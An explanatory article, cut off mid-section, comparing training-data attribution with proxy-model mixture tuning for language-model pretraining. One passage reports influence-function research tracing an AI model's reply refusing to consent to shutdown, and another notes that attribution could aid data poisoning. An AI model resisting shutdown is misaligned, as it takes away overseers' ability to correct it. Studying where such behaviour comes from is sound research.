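# Training-data attribution and data-mixture optimization: does scoring single examples add to what mixture tuning achieves?

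## What are the two ways of choosing training data, and why does the difference matter?

Training-data attribution and data-mixture optimization are two ways of choosing the text a language model learns from. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Two models of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute, can differ a good deal in ability if they learn from different text. In data-mixture optimization, the developer sets the shares of broad categories such as code, science and forum posts, usually after trying many combinations on small models. Training-data attribution, or "attribution" for short, estimates how the model's behaviour would change if the developer removed, added or reweighted a single document. Researchers study attribution partly to explain why models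 behave as they do, but a developer can also use the estimates to keep the documents that help and drop the rest.

The two methods overlap. Picking documents one at a time also changes how much code or science is in the corpus, so some of the benefit of attribution may come from changing the mixture. It takes experiments to determine how much of the benefit remains after accounting for that change.

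### From a web crawl to a training mixture

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers discard most of the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open language models, describes how the team filtered 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules (blocklists for spam and adult sites, limits on length and repetition, a language detector) removed 84.6% of them. Deleting exact copies cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by topic and added academic PDFs, code, mathematical web pages and encyclopedias. The resulting pool had 9.31 trillion tokens, but the final training set has 5.93 trillion, so the team still had to choose which data to use and in what proportions.

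A domain is a part of such a corpus, labelled by source, topic, format or a cluster that an algorithm found. A mixture is the list of shares of the training data drawn from each domain, which sum to one. The table shows the mixture of sources that the Olmo 3 team chose. Dividing the team's token counts gives the pool shares and the last column.

| Domain | Tokens in the pool | Share of the pool | Share of the final mixture | Average uses per token |
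| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.37% | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

On average, the model trained on each token of mathematical web text four or five times, and on each token of general web text 0.55 times. The general web average includes repeats. The team used only about a third of the web documents in the pool, and used the best of them more than once. They avoided using any domain more than roughly four to seven times, because repeated text soon stops teaching the model much.

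To compare mixtures, a developer needs a target, which is the loss or benchmark that the data should improve. The Olmo 3 team used a score that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct answers, measured per byte of text and averaged over a suite of test tasks. The choice of target matters a lot. When the team switched to a suite that stressed mathematics or coding, the search produced a mixture that favoured that ability.

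In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the search for a mixture as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mixture. The outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out text. Solving this directly would require a full pretraining run for every candidate mixture, which would take too much compute. Developers therefore train small proxy models and use them to predict which data will suit a larger target model. The Olmo 3 proxies had 30 million parameters, and the target models had 7 billion and 32 billion. This approach assumes that a mixture that does well on the small model also does well on the large one, and Chen and colleagues warn that a proxy only approximates the larger model's response. Published methods such as DoReMi and RegMix differ in how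 they use the proxies.

### What it means to attribute behaviour to one example

In attribution, a training document's effect is how the model's behaviour would differ if the same training run were repeated without that document. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this removal effect as the gold standard and notes that computing it exactly takes a new training run for each example. That is infeasible for a pool of ten billion documents, so attribution methods estimate the effect, mostly from gradients (the changes to the model's parameters that training on an example would produce). The result is one number per example, called an influence score, which is positive if the example helps with a stated target.

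In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) gave an example that also shows why safety researchers care. They searched for the pretraining passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The larger model seems to have learned from passages with related themes, which simple copying would not explain.

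The evidence is suggestive at best. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they computed influence for the pretrained model, not for the assistant, which had been trained further. It is also hard to tell from reading a passage why it scored highly. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the query that merely tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. The story about the ship's computer might have scored highly because it is a conversation with a machine, regardless of what the machine wanted.

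Researchers also use "attribution" for more than one counterfactual question. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, slightly changing its weight in training, and replacing the whole mixture. They argue that an estimate for one of these does not justify conclusions about another. A developer can easily forget this when ranking a corpus by scores for tiny changes of weight and then deleting half of it. *MAGIC* (2025) also distinguishes predicting how one specific model would have behaved with different data from predicting the average behaviour of models trained by the same procedure.

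### Both methods set weights

A single formula covers both methods. Let the corpus have $N$ examples, let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the training loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $i$, and give each example a weight $\lambda_i \geq 0$. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, a software framework for experiments on training data, use this formula to relate the methods, and credit the shared view to *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*. Equal weights give ordinary training. If every weight is 0 or 1, the formula describes selection, where an example is either in or out, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) accordingly calls selection a hard version of reweighting. A mixture corresponds to

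$$\lambda_i = \frac{w_k}{|D_k|} \quad \text{for every example } i \text{ in domain } D_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the domain's share and $|D_k|$ is the number of examples in it. This is simply the chance of drawing example $i$ if one first picks a domain according to the shares and then picks an example from that domain at random.

Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 code files and 9,000 forum posts, and the developer makes code 40% of the training mixture. Each code file gets a weight of 0.4/1,000, or 0.0004, and each post gets 0.6/9,000, or about 0.00007, so a code file counts six times as much as a post. But a well-explained tutorial program and a machine-generated settings file both get 0.0004, and changing the shares can't give them different weights. By weighting each example separately, the developer could raise the tutorial's weight and set the settings file's to zero.

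The influence score has a natural place in this picture. Write $L_{\text{target}}(\lambda)$ for the target loss of the model that results from training with weights $\lambda$. The score of example $i$ is then

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial \lambda_i},$$

the rate at which the target loss falls as example $i$ gains weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses the same derivative, up to the sign, as its definition of the exact influence function. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, turn it into a way of learning weights: start with all weights at one, train, differentiate the target loss back through the training run, shift the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

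Every mixture is one setting of the example weights, so in principle attribution can do at least as well as mixture tuning. In practice, nobody can find the best example weights. A mixture over the 24 topics of Olmo 3's web text has 23 free numbers, which a developer can explore with a modest number of proxy runs, but weighting each document separately would take 9.7 billion weights. Driss and colleagues describe the full problem as computationally infeasible, and to make it manageable they also learn a rule that computes an example's weight from a numerical summary of its content. *Data Optimization for LLMs* adds that badly calibrated weights can destabilize training or overemphasize narrow signals. A developer can also tune a mixture over smaller domains. The Olmo 3 team divided each of its 24 topics into 20 quality tiers, and a mixture over the resulting 480 domains can express much of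 what separate example weights could.

Driss and colleagues have some evidence that graded weights help. They trained a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, on 155,577 human judgements, aiming for good performance on science, mathematics and coding. Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that ranked examples by influence and kept only the top ones. But their procedure also computes its derivatives differently from the methods it beat, so the gap can't be attributed to grading alone. They also didn't compare it with a tuned mixture, which is the comparison that would matter most for pretraining.

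The methods that share this formula also differ in how much compute they need. As Liang and colleagues note, selection and mixing happen before or while the training batch is assembled, so the model doesn't have to process the excluded documents. With graded weights, the model has to process every example at least far enough to compute its loss.

### Document filters are something else

Before computing influence scores, a developer has usually scored every document with a method that needs less compute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common method, which is to train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from a large set of ordinary ones, score the whole corpus with it, and keep the top fraction. The Olmo 3 team trained such a classifier with instruction data, chat transcripts and plain-language answers to questions as the good documents, and ordinary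 web text as the contrast.

A document filter of this kind and an attribution method are easy to confuse because both give each document a single score. The filter's score measures how closely a document resembles the good set, and doesn't depend on what the model has already learned or what else is in the corpus. If a pool contains 500 clear explanations of photosynthesis, each worded differently enough to survive deduplication, the filter gives all 500 a high score. But removing any one of them would barely change the trained model, so an accurate influence score for each is close to zero.

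Filters can also do within-domain selection, that is, choose which examples to take from a domain once its share is fixed. One of the sampling curves in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of documents by classifier score and repeats the top 5% seven times, without using attribution. So attribution should be judged against filters like this, not just against random documents from the same domain.

The boundary is less clear in one case. Once Driss and colleagues have learned their weighting rule, they can apply it to new documents with about as little compute as a filter needs. The rule differs from a filter because they fitted it to estimated effects on a trained model.

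### Compute multipliers and marginal gains

The natural way to compare such methods is by the training compute they save. A method's compute multiplier is the compute a baseline needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the method needs to reach the same level. A multiplier of 2× means the method needs half as much compute as the baseline.

Savings from different methods overlap, so these numbers are easy to misread. Suppose that, relative to random sampling from the pool, mixture tuning alone gives a 1.6× saving in compute, attribution alone gives 2.0×, and both together give 2.1×. If the baseline run takes 100 units of compute, reaching the same performance takes 62.5 units with the tuned mixture, 50 with attribution, and about 47.6 with both. A paper that compares attribution with random data would correctly report 2×. But a developer who already tunes mixtures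 would only go from 62.5 units to 47.6, so attribution's marginal gain, meaning what it adds when the other methods are already in use, is about 1.3× (2.1/1.6). If the two methods improved entirely separate aspects of the data, the combined saving might have been 3.2× (1.6 × 2.0).

Overlap of this sort is plausible. If attribution picks many science pages and few celebrity pages, it implicitly sets a mixture, and a search with proxy models might have found much the same domain shares. Attribution would then add only the choice of documents within each domain. Likewise, on the invented figures, a developer who starts with attribution gains just 1.05× from tuning the mixture afterwards. Whichever method is applied second looks redundant, so the sensible choice depends on the resources each takes to run.

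For that reason, the comparison should include the compute each method uses. Matlin and colleagues, who argue in favour of attribution, want developers to count all the compute used for indexing, scoring and trial runs, and to give competing methods the same total. They set a demanding test for their own position, which fails if selection rules derived from attribution do not beat filters and similar low-compute selectors on new corpora at equal total compute. They report no experiments of their own, so their paper does not show how large the gain might be.

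How much attribution adds to a tuned mixture and a good filter matters for AI safety because attribution has two uses. Grosse and colleagues developed their method to understand models and reduce the risks from them, and an auditor could use such tools to investigate where a model's dangerous or deceptive behaviour came from. A developer can use the same scores to pick the documents that make the next model more capable. If attribution adds a lot, safety researchers who improve it are also speeding up capability work, and they have to weigh that against what they learn. If it adds a few percent, most of the capability benefit was available to developers anyway, and the research is much easier to justify. Some of the risk does not depend on the size of the gain, because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, a map from training sources to abilities could help someone poison a model's data or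 concentrate harmful skills in the model.

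## How do proxy models find a good mixture, and what does it gain?

How much attribution can add to a tuned mixture depends on how good tuned mixtures already are. DoReMi, RegMix and data mixing laws, three well-known ways of tuning a mixture with proxy models, all beat the default mixtures they started from, sometimes by a lot. Their advantage looks smaller, and sometimes disappears, compared with simple rules such as giving every domain the same share.

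### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only two small training runs. The developer first trains a reference model on a starting mixture, such as one that weights each domain by its size. This model had 280 million parameters in the main experiments. Its loss on a passage roughly indicates how well a small model can learn to predict that passage.

The developer then trains a proxy of the same size and adjusts the mixture during training using the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. A high excess loss means the reference model learned to predict the text but the proxy hasn't yet. The excess loss is low when text is so easy that both models predict it well or so random that neither can, and in both cases the proxy would learn little from more of it. Xie and colleagues got worse models when they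 prioritized domains only by how high the proxy's loss was, or only by how low the reference model's loss was.

Write $w_k$ for the share of domain $k$, as before, and $e_k(\theta)$ for the average excess loss per token in that domain when the proxy has parameters $\theta$. With $m$ domains, the proxy's training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, e_k(\theta).$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the highest excess loss, so the proxy has to keep its worst domain under control. This is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), an existing technique for training models that do acceptably on every group of data and not just on average. In practice the shares move gradually. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

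1. Draw a batch of examples, with every domain equally likely.
2. Compute the excess loss of each token, replace negative values with zero, and average within each domain to get $e_k$.
3. Multiply each share by $\exp(\eta e_k)$, where $\eta$ is a step size (1 in the experiments), and rescale the shares so that they sum to one.
4. Blend in 0.1% of the uniform mixture, so that no share falls to zero.
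5. Update the proxy's parameters, with each domain's loss multiplied by its new share.

Suppose three domains each have a share of one third, and their excess losses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The multipliers are then 1.22, 1.11 and 1, and the new shares are about 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%. The domain where the proxy has the most left to learn gains a little share, mostly from the domain where it has nothing left to learn. After the run, the developer discards the proxy, averages the shares over all the steps, and trains the large model on the resulting mixture.

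Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains whose creators had set the default shares by judgement. They trained models with 8 billion parameters for 200,000 steps. The DoReMi mixture raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture on five tasks, mostly factual questions, with one worked example in each prompt. The model trained on the DoReMi mixture reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, while the baseline took about 2.6 times as many. The two small runs used 8% as much compute as the full large run. Even with them included, the baseline used about 2.2 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

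In the new mixture, Pile-CC, which is general web text, went from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from ArXiv went from 10.5% to 0.4%. Yet the large model's loss fell in all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random domains need few examples, and that what the model learns from the domains in between carries over to the rest. They show in a simulation that this can happen, but not that it explains the result on The Pile.

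DoReMi gained less on Google's GLaM dataset, which has eight domains. A first run gave a model about as accurate as one trained on equal shares. Xie and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the new mixture as the reference, and this second round matched the accuracy of Google's tuned shares. That is a decent result, because Google tuned its shares using some of the test tasks and DoReMi doesn't use them. The results also suggest that there is less to gain when the domains are few and broad.

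### RegMix

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat the search for a good mixture as an ordinary prediction problem. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, giving every model 1 billion tokens from a different random mixture of the 17 Pile domains that were still publicly available. They drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that sum to one, and centred it on the domains' relative sizes so that few mixtures would call for more text than a small domain has. They also varied the distribution's spread, so that some mixtures were dominated by a few domains and others were much more even.

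RegMix uses the loss on held-out text from Pile-CC as its target. Across 64 larger models, low loss on Pile-CC correlated with good benchmark scores more strongly than low loss on any other domain. Wikipedia had been expected to be the better guide, since several benchmarks draw on it.

Liu and colleagues used the mixture and loss from each of the 512 runs to fit a regression that predicts the loss of untried mixtures. They fitted it with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. A million predictions take less than ten seconds on a processor. They then simulated a large number of mixtures and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. Averaging gives some protection against a mixture that looks good only because the regression is wrong about it.

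Liu and colleagues assume that the order of the mixtures carries over to larger models and longer runs, which they call rank invariance. They tested this on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained for 25 billion tokens on a mixture they had not used to fit the regression. The rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. A plain linear regression reached 0.88. Many short runs were also more useful than a few long ones. Training 512 proxies for 0.2 billion tokens gave better predictions than training 128 proxies for 0.8 billion.

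The table shows the 1-billion-parameter models' average performance on 14 benchmarks and the compute used to search for the training data, in floating-point operations. Online Data Mixing adjusts the shares during the final training run.

| How the training data were chosen | Average score | Compute for the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
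| Pile-CC only | 46.8 | none |
| Filtering documents by a small model's perplexity | 46.2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| The Pile's default shares | 45.1 | none |
| Online Data Mixing | 45.0 | none |

RegMix did slightly better than DoReMi with about a tenth of the search compute. The comparison is a little unfair to DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues rescaled the shares from the original DoReMi paper to 17 domains instead of running the method again. Training on general web text alone (third row) requires no search, and it gave 1.7 of the 2.2 points that RegMix gained over the default shares. Most of RegMix's gain therefore came from using much more web text, which a developer could have found out with one extra training run.

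Liu and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and RegMix beat the default shares on most tasks. The default shares were among the weakest choices at 1 billion parameters, so this result is better evidence that the mixture matters at the larger size than that a developer needs RegMix to find a good one.

### Data mixing laws

Decision trees can represent almost any relation between shares and loss, but they need a lot of runs to learn from. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a simple formula that fewer runs could pin down. They began with mixtures of only two domains, GitHub code and web text, and found that the loss on each domain fell towards a floor as its share rose, with the part above the floor shrinking exponentially. They then trained models on 32 mixtures of three domains, fitted four candidate formulas to 24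 of them and tested the formulas on the other 8. Two of the four predicted well, and they kept the one with fewer parameters:

$$L_i(w) = c_i + a_i \exp\!\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_{ij}\, w_j\Big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on held-out text from domain $i$, and $c_i$ is the part of that loss that changing the mixture can't remove. The number $a_i$ sets the scale, and $t_{ij}$ measures how training on domain $j$ affects the loss on domain $i$, with negative values meaning that it lowers the loss. On the Pile, most domains had little effect on each other, but training on dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, while training on code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

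For example, suppose the formula gives a loss on code of $1 + 2\exp(-2 w_{\text{code}})$, with no effect from other domains. The loss is 2.64 with 10% code in the mixture, 1.74 with 50%, and 1.33 with 90%. The first 40 percentage points of added code lower the loss by 0.90, and the next 40 lower it by only 0.41. As code takes share from the other domains, their losses rise at an increasing rate, so the lowest average loss usually lies between the extremes.

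When the target text does not come from any of the training domains, Ye and colleagues treat it as a blend of hidden domains. They give each hidden domain its own copy of the formula and fit the blend's proportions together with the formulas' parameters.

A formula that describes small models may not describe large ones. Ye and colleagues did not want to assume rank invariance, so they first extrapolated the loss of each mixture to the target scale, using scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as training gets longer or models get bigger. For a target model with 1 billion parameters and a run of 100,000 steps, they went through these steps:

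1. Train models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on each of 20 mixtures for 30,000 steps.
2. For each mixture and each size, fit the power law $L = E_1 + B/S^{\beta}$, where $S$ is the number of steps, and predict the loss at 100,000 steps.
3. For each mixture, fit the power law $L = E_2 + A/N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, to the four predictions, and predict the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters.
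4. Fit the mixing formula to the 20 predicted losses and find the shares that minimize it.

They chose the 20 mixtures by training the smallest model on 40 and keeping the 20 whose results best predicted all 40.

The experiment used RedPajama, an open corpus with seven domains, and measured loss on the Pile. Training on the tuned mixture reached the default mixture's final loss in 73% of the steps, a multiplier of about 1.4×. Ye and colleagues extended the default mixture's training curve and estimate that the default would need 48% more steps to catch up with the tuned model. Their mixture also led to a lower loss than the mixtures from DoReMi and DoGE, a related method that compares the gradients of whole domains.

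If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the 80 proxy runs took roughly five times as much compute as the final run, so the method would be worthwhile only for a much larger target model. But a larger target requires extrapolating further, and each of the nested fits adds error. The predicted losses in the experiment were already somewhat lower than the real ones, although they ranked the mixtures correctly.

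### Only losses, and no explanation

All three methods use only the small models' losses. The models are trained by gradient descent, but none of the methods computes a gradient for an individual document. RegMix and data mixing laws need just a table of mixtures and losses, which a developer could fill in without inspecting the models' internals. DoReMi uses the loss of each token, but only to compute an average for each domain.

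The methods also work without explaining why a domain helps. In Liu and colleagues' linear regression, a larger share of PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, was associated with lower loss on every other domain they examined. The cause could be the careful argument, the long documents, or something about the collection that nobody has thought of, and the regression cannot distinguish these possibilities. Liu and colleagues see the result as a reason to automate the choice of mixture, since people would not have guessed it. They are right if the developer only wants a lower loss.

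### Re-tests against simple rules

DoReMi and Data Mixing Laws mainly compared their results with the default mixture of a public corpus. Two later studies used stronger baselines that need no proxy models.

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several mixing methods with stratified sampling, which gives every domain the same share. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. Each existing method did worse than equal shares on at least one combination, in one case by 6.9 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

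Chen and colleagues' explanation is that each method relies on a table of numbers for how much training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$, and often gets those numbers wrong. In their formulation, DoReMi's table has zeros everywhere except where $i = j$, so its update works as if web text helped only with web text. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a huge increase in web text lowered the loss on all 22 domains of The Pile. The general form of the assumption was sound, since linear and exponential formulas fitted directly to training runs explained about 97% of the variation in loss. But the further a method's own numbers were from the fitted ones, the worse it tended to do relative to equal shares. Chen and colleagues' own method, Aioli, estimates the numbers during the final training run. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, though only by 0.27 points of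 perplexity on average.

This is weaker evidence against the methods than it sounds. Five of the six combinations had only two or three domains, so equal shares were unlikely to be far from the best mixture. Performance was measured by average loss over those same domains, which also favours equal shares. The study analysed four earlier methods in detail, but RegMix was not one of them.

The re-test by Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, is harder to dismiss. They reimplemented nine baselines and trained models on each at six compute scales, with up to 4.1 billion parameters. The corpus was Dolma, an open collection of 2.1 trillion tokens that had already been filtered and deduplicated. They ran one set of experiments with plentiful data and another that imitated a run of 1.6 trillion tokens by shrinking every domain,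 so that small domains repeated as often as they would in the longer run.

The table shows each of the nine baselines' average rank across five benchmarks at the largest scale, where 1 would mean first place on every benchmark. For DoReMi and Online Data Mixing, it shows the versions that did best in each setting.

| Mixture | Plentiful data | Scarce data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UniMax | 1.2 | 2.0 |
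| Online Data Mixing (better of two versions) | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Equal shares | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Shares set by hand for an earlier Olmo model | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| DoReMi (best of three starting mixtures) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| In proportion to domain size | 6.4 | 3.2 |

UniMax, which performed best in both settings, makes the domains' shares as equal as possible without using any domain more than a set number of times. It was designed to balance languages in multilingual models. It needs only the sizes of the domains, with no proxies or target, and the shares can be computed almost instantly.

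Held and colleagues then tried to improve on UniMax by adding information about which domains help. They trained 17 proxies, each on a single part of the corpus, measured their loss on benchmark questions, and shifted the mixture towards the parts whose proxies did well. At the largest scale, this did no better than UniMax. Among 15 methods, its average rank was 4.1 to UniMax's 3.8 with plentiful data and 5.0 to 3.7 with scarce data. When they replaced the proxies with a language model that read 256 documents from each part and rated how useful they were for the benchmarks, the average ranks improved to 3.4 and 2.9. Across all six scales, the differences were smaller and varied in direction.

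The study did not include RegMix or data mixing laws, which tune the mixture for a stated target, so it does not show that UniMax would beat them. But DoReMi's 2.6× gain is over shares that somebody picked by judgement, and the study suggests that a large part of such a gain may be available without proxy models.

### Olmix, and where the methods stand in 2026

The basic recipe in RegMix and data mixing laws is to train many proxies on different mixtures, fit a regression, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices in this recipe one at a time and built the version that the Olmo 3 team used. Its first author, Mayee Chen, also co-led the Aioli study. Most of the *Olmix* experiments tuned a mixture of 24 web-text topics, trained 1-billion-parameter models on it for 100 billion tokens, and measured their loss on the correct answers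 to 52 tasks.

In one study, the number of proxies needed grew only in proportion to the number of domains, not with its square as some earlier researchers had assumed. For m domains, 3(m + 1) proxies were enough, which makes 75 for 24 topics. Each proxy had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate all 75 together took about 7% of the compute of one final run.

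Chen and colleagues can also explain why each earlier paper recommended a different regression. The best choice depends on the number of proxies. With only 25, BiMix's power-law formula predicted best. With 75 or more, the exponential formula of data mixing laws predicted best, and even 118 proxies were too few for LightGBM. Chen and colleagues recommend fitting the exponential formula separately for each task.

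Choosing the mixture with the lowest loss predicted by the regression alone gave a worse model than adding a penalty that pulled the mixture towards the domains' natural proportions. Presumably, the mixture with the lowest predicted loss is often one whose loss the regression underestimates.

The recipe also has to stop the search from asking for text that does not exist. If domain $j$ has $N_j$ tokens, the final run has $R$ tokens, and the developer allows at most $q$ uses of each token, then the share must satisfy

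$$w_j \le \frac{q N_j}{R}.$$

If each token can be used at most four times, a domain with 5 billion tokens can make up at most 20% of a 100-billion-token run. The earlier methods of this kind that Chen and colleagues reviewed had no such limit, even though developers often want more data from a domain than they have.

The list of domains keeps changing as a team adds a new source of code or cleans up an old one. Suppose a mixture has web text, papers and code in the ratio 70:20:10, and the team replaces the code. Chen and colleagues keep the 7:2 ratio of web text to papers, treat the two as a single domain, and search only for the split between that domain and the new code. Over five such changes, ending with 64 domains, this took 74% fewer proxy runs than starting the search over each time and kept 95% of the improvement.

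The resulting mixture improved performance on the tasks by 11.6% compared with the natural distribution, where each domain's share matches its size. With a variant that recomputes a few more of the shares, the best mixture reached the baseline's final performance in 3.05× fewer training steps. But the tasks include a lot of mathematics and code, and a web-heavy pool contains little of either, so any rule that raises the shares of small domains would probably produce some of this gain. In the experiments by Held and colleagues, proportional shares performed much worse than UniMax when data were plentiful. It is therefore unclear how much of the 3.05× speedup depends on the proxies.

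Other methods change parts of this procedure. CLIMB trains its proxies in several rounds, and ADMIRE-BayesOpt uses the results so far to choose which mixture to try next, an idea from experimental design. When a new domain is added, Chameleon calculates each domain's share of the mixture from numerical summaries of the domains' content instead of training new proxies.

### When a mixture fails on a larger model

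Mixtures found on small models do not always suit large ones. Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures with models of different sizes and found that at most 10 stayed in the same order throughout. Across runs of different lengths, the number was 11. These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.97 that Liu and colleagues reported. If some mixtures are terrible and others good, a proxy can get a high correlation by telling those apart while still misordering the best few, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. Liu and colleagues could not check whether small models' rankings hold beyond 1 billion parameters, because training 64 test models with 3 billion parameters each would have taken 3.2 trillion tokens in total.

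A proxy can also be too small. In the Olmix experiments, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.90 between proxies with 30 million parameters and target models with 1 billion, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. They add that the public code for RegMix's "1M" proxies builds models closer to 15 million parameters, a size that worked well in their tests. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues don't count the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up most of a model this small.

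Larger proxies are not always better. In DoReMi, a 1-billion-parameter proxy led to a worse 8-billion-parameter model than a 280-million-parameter proxy did. The larger proxy also favoured a different collection of web pages. Xie and colleagues suspect that group DRO trains larger proxies badly, so the problem may be specific to DoReMi.

The best mixture also depends on the length of the final run. A proxy trains on so few tokens that it rarely runs out of text from a small domain, while the large model may have to repeat the same text many times. In the re-test by Held and colleagues, equal shares ranked third of nine when data were plentiful but seventh when they were scarce, while proportional shares rose from seventh to joint second. A developer who compared the two on short runs would have picked the worse one for a long run.

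Olmix deals with this by applying the limit on repetition only in its final search for the best predicted mixture. Chen and colleagues also tried restricting the proxies to mixtures that respected the limit, but the final model was worse, probably because the proxies then covered a narrower range of mixtures. As they loosened the limit, the share of software text rose and the share of literature fell, so the best mixture depended on the length of the run. But because the limit applies only in the final search, a developer who decides to train for longer can recompute the mixture without training new proxies.

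## How does attribution score a single training example, and how accurate are the scores?

Mixture tuning needs only the losses of a few dozen or a few hundred small models. The same approach would not work for single documents, because a regression with a separate term for each of 9.7 billion documents would need far too many training runs. Most attribution methods instead use gradients from one trained model. The resulting scores can be quite accurate for small changes to short training runs. They become less accurate as runs get longer and learning rates get higher, which is a problem for pretraining.

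### From a small change of weight to a score

Most of these methods descend from the influence function, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as a classical tool from robust statistics. The idea is to give one training example slightly more weight and ask how the trained parameters would move. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimize the average training loss

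$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\theta),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to example $i$, so that training minimizes $J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$. Call the new minimum $\theta^*(\epsilon)$.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$.
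3. Differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. This gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\theta^*$.
4. Solve for the movement of the parameters, which is $\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*)$.
5. Take the dot product of that movement with the gradient of the target loss. The result is the rate at which the target loss changes as example $i$ gains weight.

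The influence score is this rate with its sign reversed:

$$s_i = \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the formula predicts that the deletion would raise the target loss by $s_i/N$.

In a toy example, the formula is accurate for a large dataset but not for a very small one. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss on an observation $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, so training sets $\theta$ to the mean of the data. There are 100 observations with a mean of 3, and the target is to predict the value 4. The target gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, the gradient on an observation of 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature $H$ is 1, so the observation's score is 3. The formula predicts that deleting it would raise the target loss by 0.030, and the real increase is 0.031. With only three observations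 (1, 2 and 6), the formula predicts an increase of 1.0, but the real increase is 2.6, because the formula assumes a small change and deleting the 6 removes a third of the data.

The Hessian is in the formula because the same push moves some parameters further than others. One example can't shift the parameters much in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrains them there, but it can shift them further where the loss is nearly flat. If the curvature in one direction is a hundredth of the curvature in another, an equal push moves the parameters a hundred times as far in the flatter direction.

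### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 810 million parameters, the Hessian has about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. The older LiSSA algorithm estimates the product of $H^{-1}$ and the target gradient by repeated correction, but it often needs thousands of steps and has to start again for every new target.

Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to handle:

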